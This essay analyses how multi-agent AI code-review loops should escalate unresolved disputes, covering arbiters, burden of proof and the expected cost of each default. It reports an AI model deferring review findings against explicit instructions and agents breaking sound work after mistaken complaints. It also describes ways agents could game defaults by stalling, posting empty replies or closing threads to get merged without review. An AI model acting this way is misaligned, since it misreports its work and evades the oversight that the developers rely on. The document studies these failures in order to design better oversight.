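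If the new question resembles the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that the score is no higher than q, in which case the correct answer is in the set. This guarantee holds even if the models' probabilities are badly off, because poor probabilities only make the sets larger. In law, an option needed a probability of just 0.3% to stay in the set after the last round, and the average set held 6.9 of the ten options. In mathematics, an option needed 26%, and the average set held one.

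In the tests, the set contained the right answer 93.0% to 97.6% of the time. After the last round, the rule would have referred 81.9% of the 586 unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the 3,434 unanimous right ones to people. They would have had about 1,575 answers to review, roughly 30% of them wrong. The error rate was about 4% among the unanimous answers the rule didn't flag, compared with nearly 15% among all unanimous answers.

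A much simpler rule did almost as well. Sending a person every question where the top option had less than 95% would have caught 79.4% of the wrong agreements, while also sending 26.8% of the right ones. Compared with the conformal rule, it would have sent people about 175 fewer right answers and missed about 15 more wrong ones. The conformal rule from Wang, Xie and colleagues adds the guarantee and the shortlist.

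The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a single remaining option may still be wrong. It also applies only to a round chosen in advance. Stopping at the first round that leaves one option breaks it, because every extra round is another chance for a wrong answer to be the only one left. A review loop could avoid this problem by calibrating on past disputes as they stood when each went to the arbiter, provided that the rule for sending them stays the same. It would need many past disputes with known correct outcomes, and new ones after a change of model. A dispute over a finding also has only two or three possible outcomes, so the shortlist would be less informative than it is for a question with ten options.

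### A person

Of the four arbiters, only a person can look up a fact that nobody gave the agents or change what the work is supposed to do. Debates also seem to help people more than they help models. Carro and colleagues' human judges picked the true statement of two 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. By design, about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading only one advocate's argument didn't help. Even after a debate, the judges did only a little better than chance, and they were not experts, so the person who rules on a finding should know the system.

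AgentArmy's *Autonomous PR Review Loop* describes a working design in which three agents from different companies review a pull request and Claude fixes the problems they report. A separate program, which never edits code, counts the rounds. If comments are still open after three rounds, the program adds a decision request to the project's task list. The pull request stays blocked until a person writes down a choice and closes the decision request. Merging remains a separate decision, even when the reviewers have no comments left.

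The design treats a comment as settled once the code on that line changes, so an edit that doesn't fix the problem can make the objection disappear before anyone escalates it. It also sets no deadline for the person's reply.

Osmani, Lunt and Wang describe how the Claude Code team sorts changes by risk. A model reads each change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval, and paddo lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control testing. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. The team tracks how many human approvals and comments each change needs and how long it waits for a person. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because a rise in these would mean people were spending the saved time on repairs.

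Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documents a similar system for customers, in which a policy file sets the number of approvers for each part of the code and the strictest matching rule applies. Billing code might need two people, while test data might need only one once the automatic review has passed. The documentation also lists ways a change can merge without review. The author can count as one of the required people, a rule can let Claude approve work that nothing has reviewed, and the approval check blocks nothing until the customer makes it mandatory in GitHub. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* describes a more cautious arrangement, in which the owner of the code must approve every change.

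These tiers set who approves a change, but the same risk rating can also determine who settles a dispute. For example, a model could rule on a confusing error message, while a dispute over who can open an invoice goes to a person.

Disputes sent to a person also wait in a queue, and the wait grows long well before that person is fully occupied. If one person can rule on *s* disputes an hour and *a* arrive, both at random intervals, the average time to an answer is 1 / (*s* − *a*) hours. For someone who can handle four an hour, that average is one hour when three arrive per hour and five hours when 3.8 arrive. Changes to Anthropic's main code base rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. If 1% of 30,000 daily changes ended in a dispute and each dispute took fifteen minutes, that would be 75 hours of work a day.

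Two approval queues can also block each other. tianpan.co's *The Multi-Agent Deadlock That Hangs on Two Calendars* gives an invented example in which two agents each need something from the other, and each request waits for a different person's approval. One person is at lunch, the other is with a customer, and neither knows the other exists. This is a strict deadlock, and the work hangs for nineteen hours. LangGraph keeps a paused agent's state indefinitely, so it does not end the wait. Putting all requests in one list, with a time limit on each, would expose the cycle.

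A ruling may also come after the agents that could carry it out have stopped. For example, the Claude Code command that Osmani describes watches a pull request for at most seven days.

The opposite failure is an arbiter who answers quickly without reading. Harness Guide's *Classifier-Based Permission Systems (Auto Mode)* says that users approve about 93% of agents' permission requests regardless of risk. It cites no study for this figure, and a high rate would be correct if most requests were harmless. Anthropic has nonetheless built a mode for Claude Code in which models screen these requests in place of the user. Permission prompts are more frequent and more trivial than disputes, so fatigue may be milder for an arbiter who sees three cases a day. To discourage automatic approval, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people record their own judgment before they see the agent's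 recommendation. It also recommends that every escalation policy state how many cases it expects to send to humans, since a percentage alone doesn't show whether anyone has time for them.

### What the escalation note should contain

A person who receives forty messages of argument will skim them, so the program should build a short note from the findings record. For the invoice feature, the note could look like this.

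| Part of the note | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A customer can download any number of invoices per minute. Blocking, open for three reviews. |
| Best evidence for it | The invoice code contains no limit, and no test covers one. |
| Best evidence against it | The author reports a limit in the server's settings, but neither agent can open them. |
| What would settle it | The relevant line of the settings, or a test in which the sixty-first request in a minute fails. |
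| Options | Accept the change; uphold the finding; send it back once to add a limit in the invoice code. |
| Who decides | The engineer responsible for customer accounts. |
| If nobody replies by noon tomorrow | The change stays unmerged and the finding stays open. |

This note would probably take its reader two minutes, mostly to open the settings file. The fourth row is the most useful because it often lets the reader look up a fact instead of deciding whom to believe. The owner should be a named person or role, since everyone on a team can easily ignore a request sent to the whole team. The last row requires the operator to decide in advance what happens if nobody replies.

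### Whether easy escalation makes agents concede less

Labour economists have long worried that arbitration discourages compromise, which they call the chilling effect. If a union and an employer both expect the arbitrator to split the difference, each does better by holding an extreme position, and the talks stall. One remedy is final-offer arbitration, used in baseball salary disputes, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's offer without changing it, so an extreme offer is likely to lose.

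Something similar could happen in a review loop. A reviewer whose instructions mention an arbiter has less reason to withdraw a weak finding, and the author has less reason to make a small fix. But unlike unions, agents gain nothing from winning unless their training or instructions reward it. An agent that starts each run with a fresh context also can't learn from past rulings, so the wording of its instructions may matter more than whether there is an arbiter. Some chilling might even help an author agent like Lopopolo's, which at first gave in to every comment.

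Neither HCP-MAD nor *From Debate to Decision* compares agents that expect an arbiter with agents that don't, so neither tests whether expecting one makes agents hold out instead of conceding. An operator could make this comparison by replaying the same past disputes twice and telling the agents about the arbiter only the second time. If more disputes reach the arbiter in the second run, and it finds one side plainly wrong in most of the extra ones, the agents are holding out.

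Until someone has run that test, baseball's rule that the arbitrator must choose one side's final offer is an easy precaution. It also suits code, because a compromise between rejecting an email change and ignoring it would be a program that none of the reviewers asked for.

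## Choosing what happens when nobody decides, and who must prove their case

The engineer has until noon tomorrow to reply to the escalation note for the invoice feature. If the engineer doesn't reply, whatever the program does with the change is the default outcome. If the program merges the change, the author agent gets its way without convincing anyone, so the reviewer agent carries the burden of proof, meaning it must persuade somebody before noon or lose. If the program keeps the change out, the author agent carries the burden.

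Engineers call this choice failing open or failing closed, as when an electric lock opens or stays shut in a power cut. A review loop fails open if it lets work through despite an unresolved objection, and fails closed if it holds the work back. Operators have more than these two options, and the table applies six defaults to the dispute over the missing download limit.

| Default | What happens to the invoice feature | Who wins if nobody decides | Who must convince |
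|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the author's latest version | It merges without a limit in the invoice code | Author | Reviewer |
| Keep the existing code | It stays out | Reviewer | Author |
| Apply the reviewer's demand | An agent adds a limit, and it merges | Reviewer | Author |
| Return to the last approved version | An earlier draft merges, or nothing does if no draft won approval | Reviewer, on everything added since | Author |
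| Accept with the objection recorded | It merges, and the limit becomes a follow-up task | Author | Reviewer |
| Decide by severity | It stays out if the finding is blocking and merges if it is minor | Reviewer on blocking findings, author on the rest | Author on blocking findings, reviewer on the rest |

Applying the reviewer's demand by default produces code that nobody has reviewed. The demand can also be ambiguous, as it was when Contrast Security's reviewers asked for three different repairs. This default is reasonable only when the demand is one small change with a test.

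Deciding unresolved disputes by severity shifts the disagreement to the severity label. A reviewer that sets its own labels could win any such dispute by calling its finding severe, so someone other than the two agents should check the label.

### Two meanings of "status quo"

Two operators could both write "keep the status quo" in their policies and get opposite results, because the phrase has two possible meanings in a review. For the shop's customers, the status quo is the code running today, which has no invoice downloads. For the agents in round three, it could equally be the author's current draft, which has downloads but no limit. Under either reading, whoever wants a change must justify it, so the author must justify the feature if the baseline is the running code, and the reviewer must justify the limit if the baseline is the draft.

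Legal defaults can either block an action or allow it. The legal scholar Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that people need the state's permission to drive, but the state must justify confining them. New code is more like a new driver, which is a reason to take "status quo" to mean the code already running.

However, the running code is not always the safe choice. In Contrast Security's run, keeping the existing code would have kept the bypass the reviewers objected to. An operator should therefore name the exact version the loop falls back on, and make an exception for changes that fix a fault customers are already exposed to.

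### Producing evidence, persuading and the standard of proof

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into parts. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence to avoid losing by default. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if both sides' evidence doesn't settle the matter. The standard of proof is how convinced the judge has to be. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) builds these ideas into a formal model that a computer can run.

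Their model assigns the burden of production by sorting the premises of an argument into three kinds. An ordinary premise needs evidence from the start. An assumption is accepted until somebody questions it. An exception would defeat the argument, but it counts only if the other side produces evidence for it. The reviewer's finding about downloads contains all three.

| Kind of premise | Example | Who must produce evidence |
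|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | The invoice code contains no limit | Reviewer, from the start |
| Assumption | Unlimited downloads would harm the shop | Reviewer, once the author questions it |
| Exception | The server in front already limits downloads | Author |

The reviewer can point to the invoice code, so it has met its burden of proof. The author has only asserted that the server has a limit, so the finding stands for now.

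Reviewers often ask a question instead of making a claim, for example "what if a customer requests a thousand invoices at once?" Gordon and colleagues describe two theories of how this affects the burden of proof. In the first, the other side loses the point if it doesn't answer. In the second, the questioner must first support the question with some evidence. The first theory suits a review loop poorly, because a model can produce questions with almost no computation. In Qiu and Gill's table-writing case, one speculative question was enough to spoil a working patch.

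Gordon and colleagues choose between the theories case by case, giving the burden to whoever has better access to the evidence. They expect someone who doubts an expert's reliability to give an example, since showing one mistake is easier than proving there were none. Likewise, a reviewer that predicts a crash should supply the input that causes it, because the author can't easily prove that no such input exists. Hay and Spier (1997) argue that placing the burden carefully can minimise what the parties spend on gathering evidence. An agent that can open a file should therefore have to open it. Neither agent can open the server's settings, so the loop should refer a dispute about them to somebody who can before it applies any default.

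The burden of persuasion matters once both sides have produced evidence. Suppose the author obtains the settings and quotes a line that allows each customer 60 requests a minute. The reviewer then finds a test server log in which one account downloaded 300 invoices in a minute. If the arbiter is still unsure, the finding stays open when the author must show that the limit works, and closes when the reviewer must show that it doesn't.

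Gordon and colleagues describe a murder trial with the same structure. One witness testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, and another testifies that the defendant had time to run away. If neither testimony outweighs the other, the self-defence claim succeeds in a criminal case, where the prosecution must disprove it, and fails in a civil case, where the defendant must prove it.

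Gordon and colleagues define three standards of proof without percentages, which suits agents because their stated probabilities are often unreliable. The weakest, "scintilla of evidence", requires one argument for the claim whose premises hold. "Best argument" requires an argument that outranks every surviving argument against the claim. The strictest, "dialectical validity", requires that no argument against the claim survive. The author's claim that the server limits downloads meets the weakest standard because of the settings line. It fails the strictest because of the log, and it meets the middle one only if the arbiter ranks the settings above the log. The weakest standard can't settle the dispute, because the opposite claim meets it too.

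The standard can also be a number. Suppose an arbiter reads both sides and estimates the chance that a finding is right.

| Who must convince, and how strongly | The finding blocks the merge if its chance of being right is |
|---|---|
| Reviewer, with 75% confidence | 75% or more |
| Reviewer, more likely than not | more than 50% |
| Author, more likely than not | 50% or more |
| Author, with 75% confidence | more than 25% |

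The two middle rules differ only when the chance is exactly 50%. As long as an arbiter gives an answer, the strength of proof required matters far more than who wins exact ties, so Kaplow can treat the default as immaterial when he analyses decisions about permits. But his tribunal always rules, while a review loop that reaches its cap may have no arbiter. Every unresolved dispute then counts as a tie, and the default decides it.

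If reviewers have to prove more, the loop holds back less sound work but more bugs ship, because a stricter standard doesn't help the arbiter tell good findings from bad ones. Roughly speaking, as Kaplow puts it, the accuracy of the system sets the number of errors and the burden of proof divides them between the two kinds. Reducing both kinds takes better evidence, such as access to the settings file.

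Kaplow's larger argument is that the burden of proof also changes how people behave before they reach a tribunal. It could affect agents similarly. A reviewer that must attach a failing test to every finding may stop reporting faults that are hard to test, such as two requests that only occasionally interfere with each other. An author that must prove each edit safe may add too much defensive code.

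### What existing systems demand of each side

By default, findings from Anthropic's Code Review service don't block a merge, because the check it adds to a pull request always finishes as "neutral". Resolving a finding's thread dismisses the finding, and the reviewer doesn't answer replies, so it has to convince whoever controls the merge with its original comment. A team that wants the opposite default can have its own software read the number of Important findings from the check and block the merge.

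Anthropic's Claude Code team uses that opposite default for both its code review and its separate security review, as Osmani, Lunt and Wang explain. Other agents vote on each of the code reviewer's findings, which puts a burden of production on the reviewer. Once a finding survives the vote, the burden moves to the author. A company selling to thousands of teams has good reason to leave this choice to them, since it can't know how much trouble a false alarm causes each one.

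CodeRabbit, which sells another AI reviewer, offers a fail-closed mode called Automatic Approvals. Once a team turns it on (it is off by default), the reviewer requests changes for each blocking finding and withholds approval until the change meets every requirement. Teams can limit blocking to critical findings, or to major and critical ones. An actionable finding with no severity label still blocks, and a review that fails never leads to approval.

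In the same mode, however, the author of a pull request can by default post a command that closes the reviewer's threads and can approve the change without a completed review of the latest version. Only a few overrides, including any risk limits the team has set, still apply. An author agent posting from that account could do the same. A team can stop authors from using the command, but they can still resolve threads one at a time, which can lead to approval once the change meets the other requirements.

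Other systems let the author agent judge the objections itself. According to Osmani, Claude Code's "/ship" command reviews the change and then fixes the findings it "judges as valid". It treats a comment from an additional reviewing bot as a claim to check against the code, which puts the burden of proof on the bot. A workflow on skills.sh, a site that shares instructions for agents, tells the author agent to write down why a finding is invalid and then mark it "resolved". Fixed findings get the same label, so a later reader has to open each entry to see whether the finding was fixed or rejected.

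A developer's 2026 blog post, *Observations From Building a PR Review Loop*, describes a more careful division. The reviewer sees only the text of the changed lines, because the developer treats every pull request as untrusted input and doesn't want an agent that reads it to have tools. The reviewer therefore raises every problem it can't rule out. The author agent, which the post calls the worker, can check these objections against the full code. But when an objection was wrong, the worker would either try to fix something anyway or abandon the task. The problem became more pressing when a switch from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the approval rate by about half.

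The developer then told the worker that the reviewer had seen only the changed lines, that the worker could dismiss, fix or escalate each objection separately, and that "the burden is on you". The worker can't dismiss an objection just because it can't confirm it. It has to check the code and then either make the fix or state what it found. The principle of better access would also put the burden on the worker, because it can see the files and the reviewer can't. The worker also has to persuade the reviewer, whose approval the change still needs. If they don't settle within a set number of rounds, the loop calls the developer.

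The loop now ends in approval more often, and many of the developer's projects then merge the change automatically. The post gives no counts, and more approvals would not by themselves prove that the decisions had improved. The reviewer can't open the files, so it has to rely on the worker's description of them, and it could accept a confident but wrong reply, as Qiu and Gill's critic did. The loop would be safer if the worker had to quote the relevant lines and ordinary code checked that they exist, as FilingLoop does with its quotations.

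### Defaults that nobody chose

If an operator doesn't choose a default, the program still does something when the loop stops, often returning the last draft. tianpan.co's *The Verifier Loop That Couldn't Converge* argues that this is often the dominant outcome on hard tasks, where the checking model rejects the last allowed draft and the system ships it anyway. In other cases an unstated tiebreaker picks the first accepted, highest-scoring or most recent draft. The essay describes the result as a budget limit presented as a quality check. It offers no data, but one of Qiu and Gill's protocols works this way on purpose.

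A timeout can also be mistaken for approval. If a program merges any change that has no open findings, it will merge a change whose review crashed before posting any findings. Viewport's *Approval policies*, the documentation of a tool that manages approvals in software workflows, describes a better arrangement. The team sets how long a request waits, such as 30 minutes, and whether the tool then denies it, passes it to someone else or keeps holding it, none of which approves the request by default.

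Limits on the reviewer can change the outcome as well. cubic, another AI code reviewer, limits the number of comments it places on a change, and findings beyond that limit never block approval. A change with many faults could therefore be approved if a serious one fell beyond the limit. Similarly, if a loop lets a reviewer formally request changes only five times and posts later findings as ordinary comments, a security hole found in the sixth round has the same status as a remark about a variable name.

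Size can have a similar effect. CodeRabbit skips changes that are too large to review and by default leaves them unapproved. A team can choose to have skipped changes approved instead. If the team has also set no risk limit, an author could then get approval by making a change too large to review.

The label "deferred" is the hardest of these defaults to notice because it looks like a decision. A developer writing for O'Reilly used Claude to plan and supervise work on an open-source tool, and told it to fix every outstanding problem in the current release. Claude deferred 11 of 15 code-review findings to a later release that the developer had not planned. Another time, it said it would defer two concerns unless the developer wanted them fixed now, then recorded both as deferred in the same response. A search of about six weeks of conversations found more than a dozen cases of pressure to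 defer, five of them with the instruction visible. The count is approximate because Claude did the search.

A program can prevent this by refusing any deferral that the author agent enters itself or that doesn't point to an existing task.

### Winning by not answering

If the review loop accepts the author's latest version after three rounds, an author agent can get its change merged by posting three empty replies. Trying to fix the reviewer's finding takes more work and risks new objections. If the loop instead keeps the existing code, the reviewer can win by repeating its objection until the rounds run out. Neither agent has to plan this. Under the first rule, an author agent that has crashed or lost the finding from its context also gets its change merged.

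The O'Reilly case is the closest of these examples to observed stalling, but it doesn't look strategic. The model deferred openly and quoted the instruction it was breaking. A colleague of the developer suggested that the model can't leave an item open, so it relabels the item when it doesn't fix it. That explanation is an outsider's guess, and the model's own account of its motives would be no more reliable. The argument that an author or reviewer agent would stall deliberately, because it knows that the default favours it, seems so far to rest only on incentives. It would be stronger for an agent whose training rewarded it for merged changes or upheld findings.

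Courts discourage silence by holding it against the silent party. Gordon and colleagues explain that under Dutch civil law, a claimant must first support a claim with evidence, and the court must then accept whatever the other party doesn't question. A review loop can apply this rule to both agents. If the reviewer gives evidence and the author doesn't answer, the finding stands. If the author answers with evidence and the reviewer doesn't respond, the finding closes. The default then settles only disputes in which both agents have engaged.

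For this to work, an empty reply has to count as no reply. *Observations From Building a PR Review Loop* does this in its worker prompt, which calls "I could not confirm the reviewer's concern" a shrug. Both agents also need a chance to respond before the cap takes effect. Otherwise, the last to speak can introduce evidence that the other has no chance to answer.

### The case for each side

The author agent usually knows more about the task than the reviewer. It has the engineer's request, the plan and the reasons for earlier choices, while the reviewer may have only the changed lines. Some human projects trust authors for similar reasons. nf-core is a community that maintains software for analysing biological data, and its *Review process scope* lets authors merge an approved change while questions remain open, provided they have addressed those questions to a "common-sense level of satisfaction".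 Lopopolo's team likewise told its reviewer to lean towards merging.

Letting the author win ties also protects working code from needless edits. The O'Reilly article cites a May 2026 study, *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, which gave agents 200 coding tasks where the right move was to change nothing. The agents made unwanted changes 35% to 65% of the time. Requiring them to act on every unproven objection could lead to more of these changes.

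The reviewer's advantage is that it didn't write the code. Bernstein's *Review-bot acknowledgement protocol* makes the findings of two commercial reviewers part of its merge check on the grounds that treating them as advice lets real defects ship, but it gives no measurements to support this. In paddo's logs, another company's model found a serious bug in 29 of its 51 second reviews. This is better evidence for giving weight to a reviewer from a different company than to a second copy of the author's model.

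Both arguments matter less than whether somebody can undo the mistake. Osmani, Lunt and Wang's team releases changes to Anthropic employees first, behind switches that can turn a feature off quickly, and reverts broken builds. With those protections, the damage can be small and short if the author wrongly wins a tie. If the agents disagree about a confusing error message behind such a switch, merging the change and recording the objection is a sensible default. But no rollback can retrieve invoices that strangers have already downloaded, or reliably recover a payment sent to the wrong account. For changes to data access, payments or deletion, the existing code should stay until a person decides, as in AgentArmy's loop, unless the existing code is the danger.

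Reversibility affects how much proof to require as well as who must provide it. Kaplow compares permission for future conduct to approving a drug. A regulator may approve a drug that helps fewer than half of patients if the benefit is dramatic and the side effects are mild. Similarly, a finding with a 20% chance of being right can justify holding back a change that might expose every customer's invoices, while one with a 60% chance may not justify delaying a change that takes a minute to undo.

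## Calculating which default costs least

Whether to hold or accept disputed work depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the open objection is valid, *L* the loss from accepting work with a real defect, and *D* the loss from holding sound work. Accepting costs *L* when the objection is valid, so its expected loss is *pL*. Holding costs *D* when the objection is invalid, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*D*. Holding is therefore cheaper when *pL* is more than (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to

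*p* > *D* / (*L* + *D*).

Only the ratio of *L* to *D* matters, so *D* can be set to 1. As an illustration, suppose *D* is the loss from shipping the invoice feature a week late. If unlimited downloads could take the shop offline, *L* might be 20, and the loop should hold the feature whenever *p* is above 1/21 (4.8%). If the team can switch the feature off within minutes, *L* might be only 2, and the threshold rises to 1/3 (33%).

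### Why persistence changes the odds

The overall share of a reviewer's objections that turn out to be valid is not a reliable estimate of *p* for a dispute that has reached the cap. Valid objections may settle faster or more slowly than invalid ones in earlier rounds, so even if half of all objections are usually valid, the share among disputes that reach the cap may be higher or lower than 50%.

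Let *q* be the chance that an objection is valid when the reviewer first raises it. Suppose a valid objection stays open through any given round with probability *v*, and an invalid one with probability *w*. After *n* rounds, the chance that an objection still open is valid is

*p* = *q*·*v*ⁿ / (*q*·*v*ⁿ + (1 − *q*)·*w*ⁿ).

To see the effect, start with 1,000 objections, half of them valid, and use the invented rates *v* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.7.

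| After round | Valid, still open | Invalid, still open | Share valid | Share valid if *v* and *w* change places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 350 | 36% | 64% |
| 2 | 80 | 245 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 32 | 172 | 16% | 84% |

With these rates, the author usually gives way soon when it is wrong, while the reviewer tends to hold on when it is wrong. If they still disagree about an objection at round three, the author is probably right, because it would probably have fixed the problem by then if it were wrong. In general, a continuing dispute is evidence for the side that concedes sooner when wrong.

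Both agents affect both rates. A valid objection stays open only if the author fails to fix the problem and the reviewer doesn't withdraw the objection. If the author fixes half of valid objections in a round and the reviewer wrongly withdraws a fifth of the rest, the share that stays open, *v*, is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. An invalid objection stays open only if the reviewer doesn't withdraw it and the author doesn't give in.

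### What a person's answer is worth

With *p* at 16%, the cheaper default depends on the losses.

| | *L* = 20, *D* = 1 | *L* = 2, *D* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from accepting | 3.14 | 0.31 |
| Expected loss from holding | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Cheaper default | Hold | Accept |

If *v* and *w* change places, *p* is 84% and holding is cheaper in both cases.

Suppose the loop can ask a person who always rules correctly, at a cost of *H* for their time and the wait. A correct ruling removes the expected loss of the default, so asking is worthwhile only when *H* is below the smaller of *pL* and (1 − *p*)*D*. That limit is 0.84 if *L* is 20 and 0.31 if *L* is 2. If a week's delay costs the shop $200, the limits are about $169 and $63. A fifteen-minute ruling that costs $30 would be worthwhile in both cases, but an hour's investigation at $120 would be worthwhile only when *L* is 20.

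The limit is highest when *p* is at the threshold, where the two defaults cost the same. There it equals *LD*/(*L* + *D*), which is 0.95 for *L* = 20 and 0.67 for *L* = 2. Asking is never worth more than *D*, however much a defect might cost, because the loop can always hold the work instead.

If the person rules wrongly with probability *e* in either direction, asking has an extra expected cost of *e*(*pL* + (1 − *p*)*D*). With *L* = 20 and *e* = 5%, this lowers the highest cost at which asking is worthwhile from 0.84 to 0.64. If the person is wrong more than about 21% of the time, holding the work without asking has a lower expected cost, even if asking has no other cost.

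### How readily author agents give in

The most direct measurements of *v* and *w* come from experiments in which someone criticises an agent's finished work. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) gave five Gemini models 20 finished reports and calculations. Fifteen were sound but received a mistaken complaint, and five were flawed and received a valid one. The third column is calculated from each model's pass rates.

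| Model | Sound drafts broken after a mistaken complaint | Flawed drafts fixed after a valid one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 14 of 15 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 8 of 15 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 of 15 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 4.0 Argon | 0 of 15 | 4 of 5 |

Together, the models fixed 24 of 25 flawed drafts and broke 41 of 75 sound ones. If the critic never withdraws a complaint, and a complaint closes only when the draft is fixed or broken, that gives *v* = 0.04 and *w* = 0.45. Starting from *q* = 50%, *p* is about 8% after one round. This estimate depends on one unfixed draft, though, and a true failure rate of 15% would also be compatible with that result and would raise *p* to 25%.

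The pooled figures also average over large differences between models. The model that never gave in to a mistaken complaint was also the only one that left a real flaw in place. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave in every time, so a dispute with it would never reach the cap.

Much of the damage therefore happens before any default applies. Of 100 objections, half of them valid, these rates would leave 25 open after one round, only two of them valid. The author would also have broken 27 sound drafts, and a default can't fix those because their disputes have closed.

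Bui reduced this damage by having the agent list its main claims, evidence and confidence before it read the complaint. The agents then broke 12% of sound drafts and still fixed 92% of flawed ones. Writing the list after reading the complaint helped much less, and the agents broke 45% of sound drafts. With the earlier list, *p* hardly changes (8%), but 48 of 100 objections would still be open after a round instead of 25, so more disputes would go to the arbiter or the default.

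The rates are different in coding. When Bui mixed valid bug reports with mistaken complaints during unfinished work, Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed 52% of the real bugs, and its published scores imply that it broke about 5% of the parts that worked. This gives *v* = 0.48 and *w* = 0.95, so *p* is 34% after one round from an even start. But an author can also give in without breaking code. In a related test with only mistaken complaints, the same model made an unnecessary edit after 80% of them, usually without breaking anything. If any edit satisfies the reviewer, *w* falls to 0.20 and *p* rises to 70%. An operator therefore has to measure how often objections close, as well as how often the author breaks something.

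Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested a situation closer to the dispute over the server's settings. They falsely blamed agents for a fault when the agents couldn't reach the system containing the fact that would clear them. Across fourteen models, agents damaged correct work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60% (MiniMax M2.7) of runs. The rate also varied with the program running the model. Grok 4.5 did damage in 27% of runs under Claude Code and 43% under OpenCode, another coding tool, so a rate measured in one setup may not hold in another.

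Mao and colleagues then told two of the models not to undo verified work without new, checkable evidence. The share of damaging runs fell from 42% to 13%. The test included no valid accusations, so it can't show whether the rule also made agents ignore real faults. When Bui simply told a model to stand firm, more insistent prompts also made it reject more valid hints.

### How readily reviewer agents withdraw

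There is less evidence about the reviewer's half of *v* and *w*, and there seem to be no measurements of how often a reviewer agent withdraws valid objections compared with invalid ones. Related experiments suggest that reviewers do give up valid objections. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models judging a claim endorsed a counterargument more often when it came as a follow-up, as the author's reply always does in a review loop, than when they saw both sides at once. Detailed reasoning made the models more likely to yield, even if its conclusion was wrong.

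*SLMJury* (2026) tested debates among copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B. When the copies disagreed at first, wrong arguments swayed the one with the right answer 35–40% of the time. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared the labels a debating panel chose with those of a single reference model. Where the labels differed, the panel's was correct 54%, 50% and 30% of the time on three datasets. If agents give up right positions as readily as wrong ones, *v* equals *w*, and *p* stays at *q* however long the dispute lasts.

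Requiring evidence may also help here. After Qiu and Gill saw their critic yield to a reviewer that cited no code, they changed the prompts. The critic had to either cite code or say that it couldn't, and the reviewer had to answer an uncited concern with code before keeping or dropping the finding. On 100 real code changes, the review score, which penalises both missed and spurious comments, rose from 0.457 to 0.533.

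### How often the objection was right to begin with

Published figures for *q* range from under 10% to over 99%, mostly because they count different things. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had answered. The developers accepted 36%, rejected 56% and discussed the rest. But *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) points out that this rejection rate is not a false-alarm rate, since developers also reject correct comments that don't fit their plans. Among comments about how the code functions, developers rejected 36% as invalid, a category that includes redundant and out-of-scope remarks. The sample also excludes the roughly 90% of comments that nobody answered.

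Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that authors at OpenAI changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* states that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings incorrect. The Anthropic figure is a weak guide to *q*, because engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

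*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the definition matters. Evaluators judged 85% of coding agents' bug reports valid, but fewer than 9% matched a bug that the projects' maintainers had fixed. For the threshold, a true objection that nobody would ever act on should have an *L* close to zero.

The value of *q* also depends on how often the author is wrong. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude models review 90 patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. A stricter set of tests and a later check found 55 of them wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and 2 of the 35 correct ones. If one patch in six is wrong, as in the benchmark's wider data, about 65% of its rejections are justified. That share rises to 90% if half are wrong and falls to 33% if one in twenty is. The same reviewer's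 objections are therefore less reliable when the author is better. The 65% may also be too high, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

The choice of reviewer also matters. For Claude Haiku 5.5 at medium effort, the figure is 27% when one patch in six is wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), three GPT models reviewed matched pairs of right and wrong programs. They rejected 48–63% of the wrong programs written by other models, but also 45–61% of the right ones, so a rejection was very weak evidence that a program was wrong. They rejected their own programs, right or wrong, much less often.

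Finally, *q* falls in later rounds. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, about 34% of the distinct findings in a first review matched planted errors, but only about 10% of the findings a second review added did. A loop should therefore start the calculation for each objection with the *q* of the round in which the reviewer first raised it.

### The example with measured rates

The table gives *p* after one round, calculated from three of these values of *q* and the rates from Bui's tests. Each cell also gives the default with the lower expected loss, first for *L* = 20 and then for *L* = 2. The losses are still invented, and the measurements come from different models and tasks, so the results are rough.

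| Starting chance, *q* | Reports (*v* = 0.04, *w* = 0.45) | Coding, objection closes if the code breaks (*v* = 0.48, *w* = 0.95) | Coding, objection closes after any edit (*v* = 0.48, *w* = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, new in a second review | 1.0%: accept, accept | 5.4%: hold, accept | 21%: hold, accept |
| 34%, first review | 4.3%: accept, accept | 20%: hold, accept | 55%: hold, hold |
| 65%, Opus 5.5 rejecting a patch | 14%: hold, accept | 48%: hold, hold | 82%: hold, hold |

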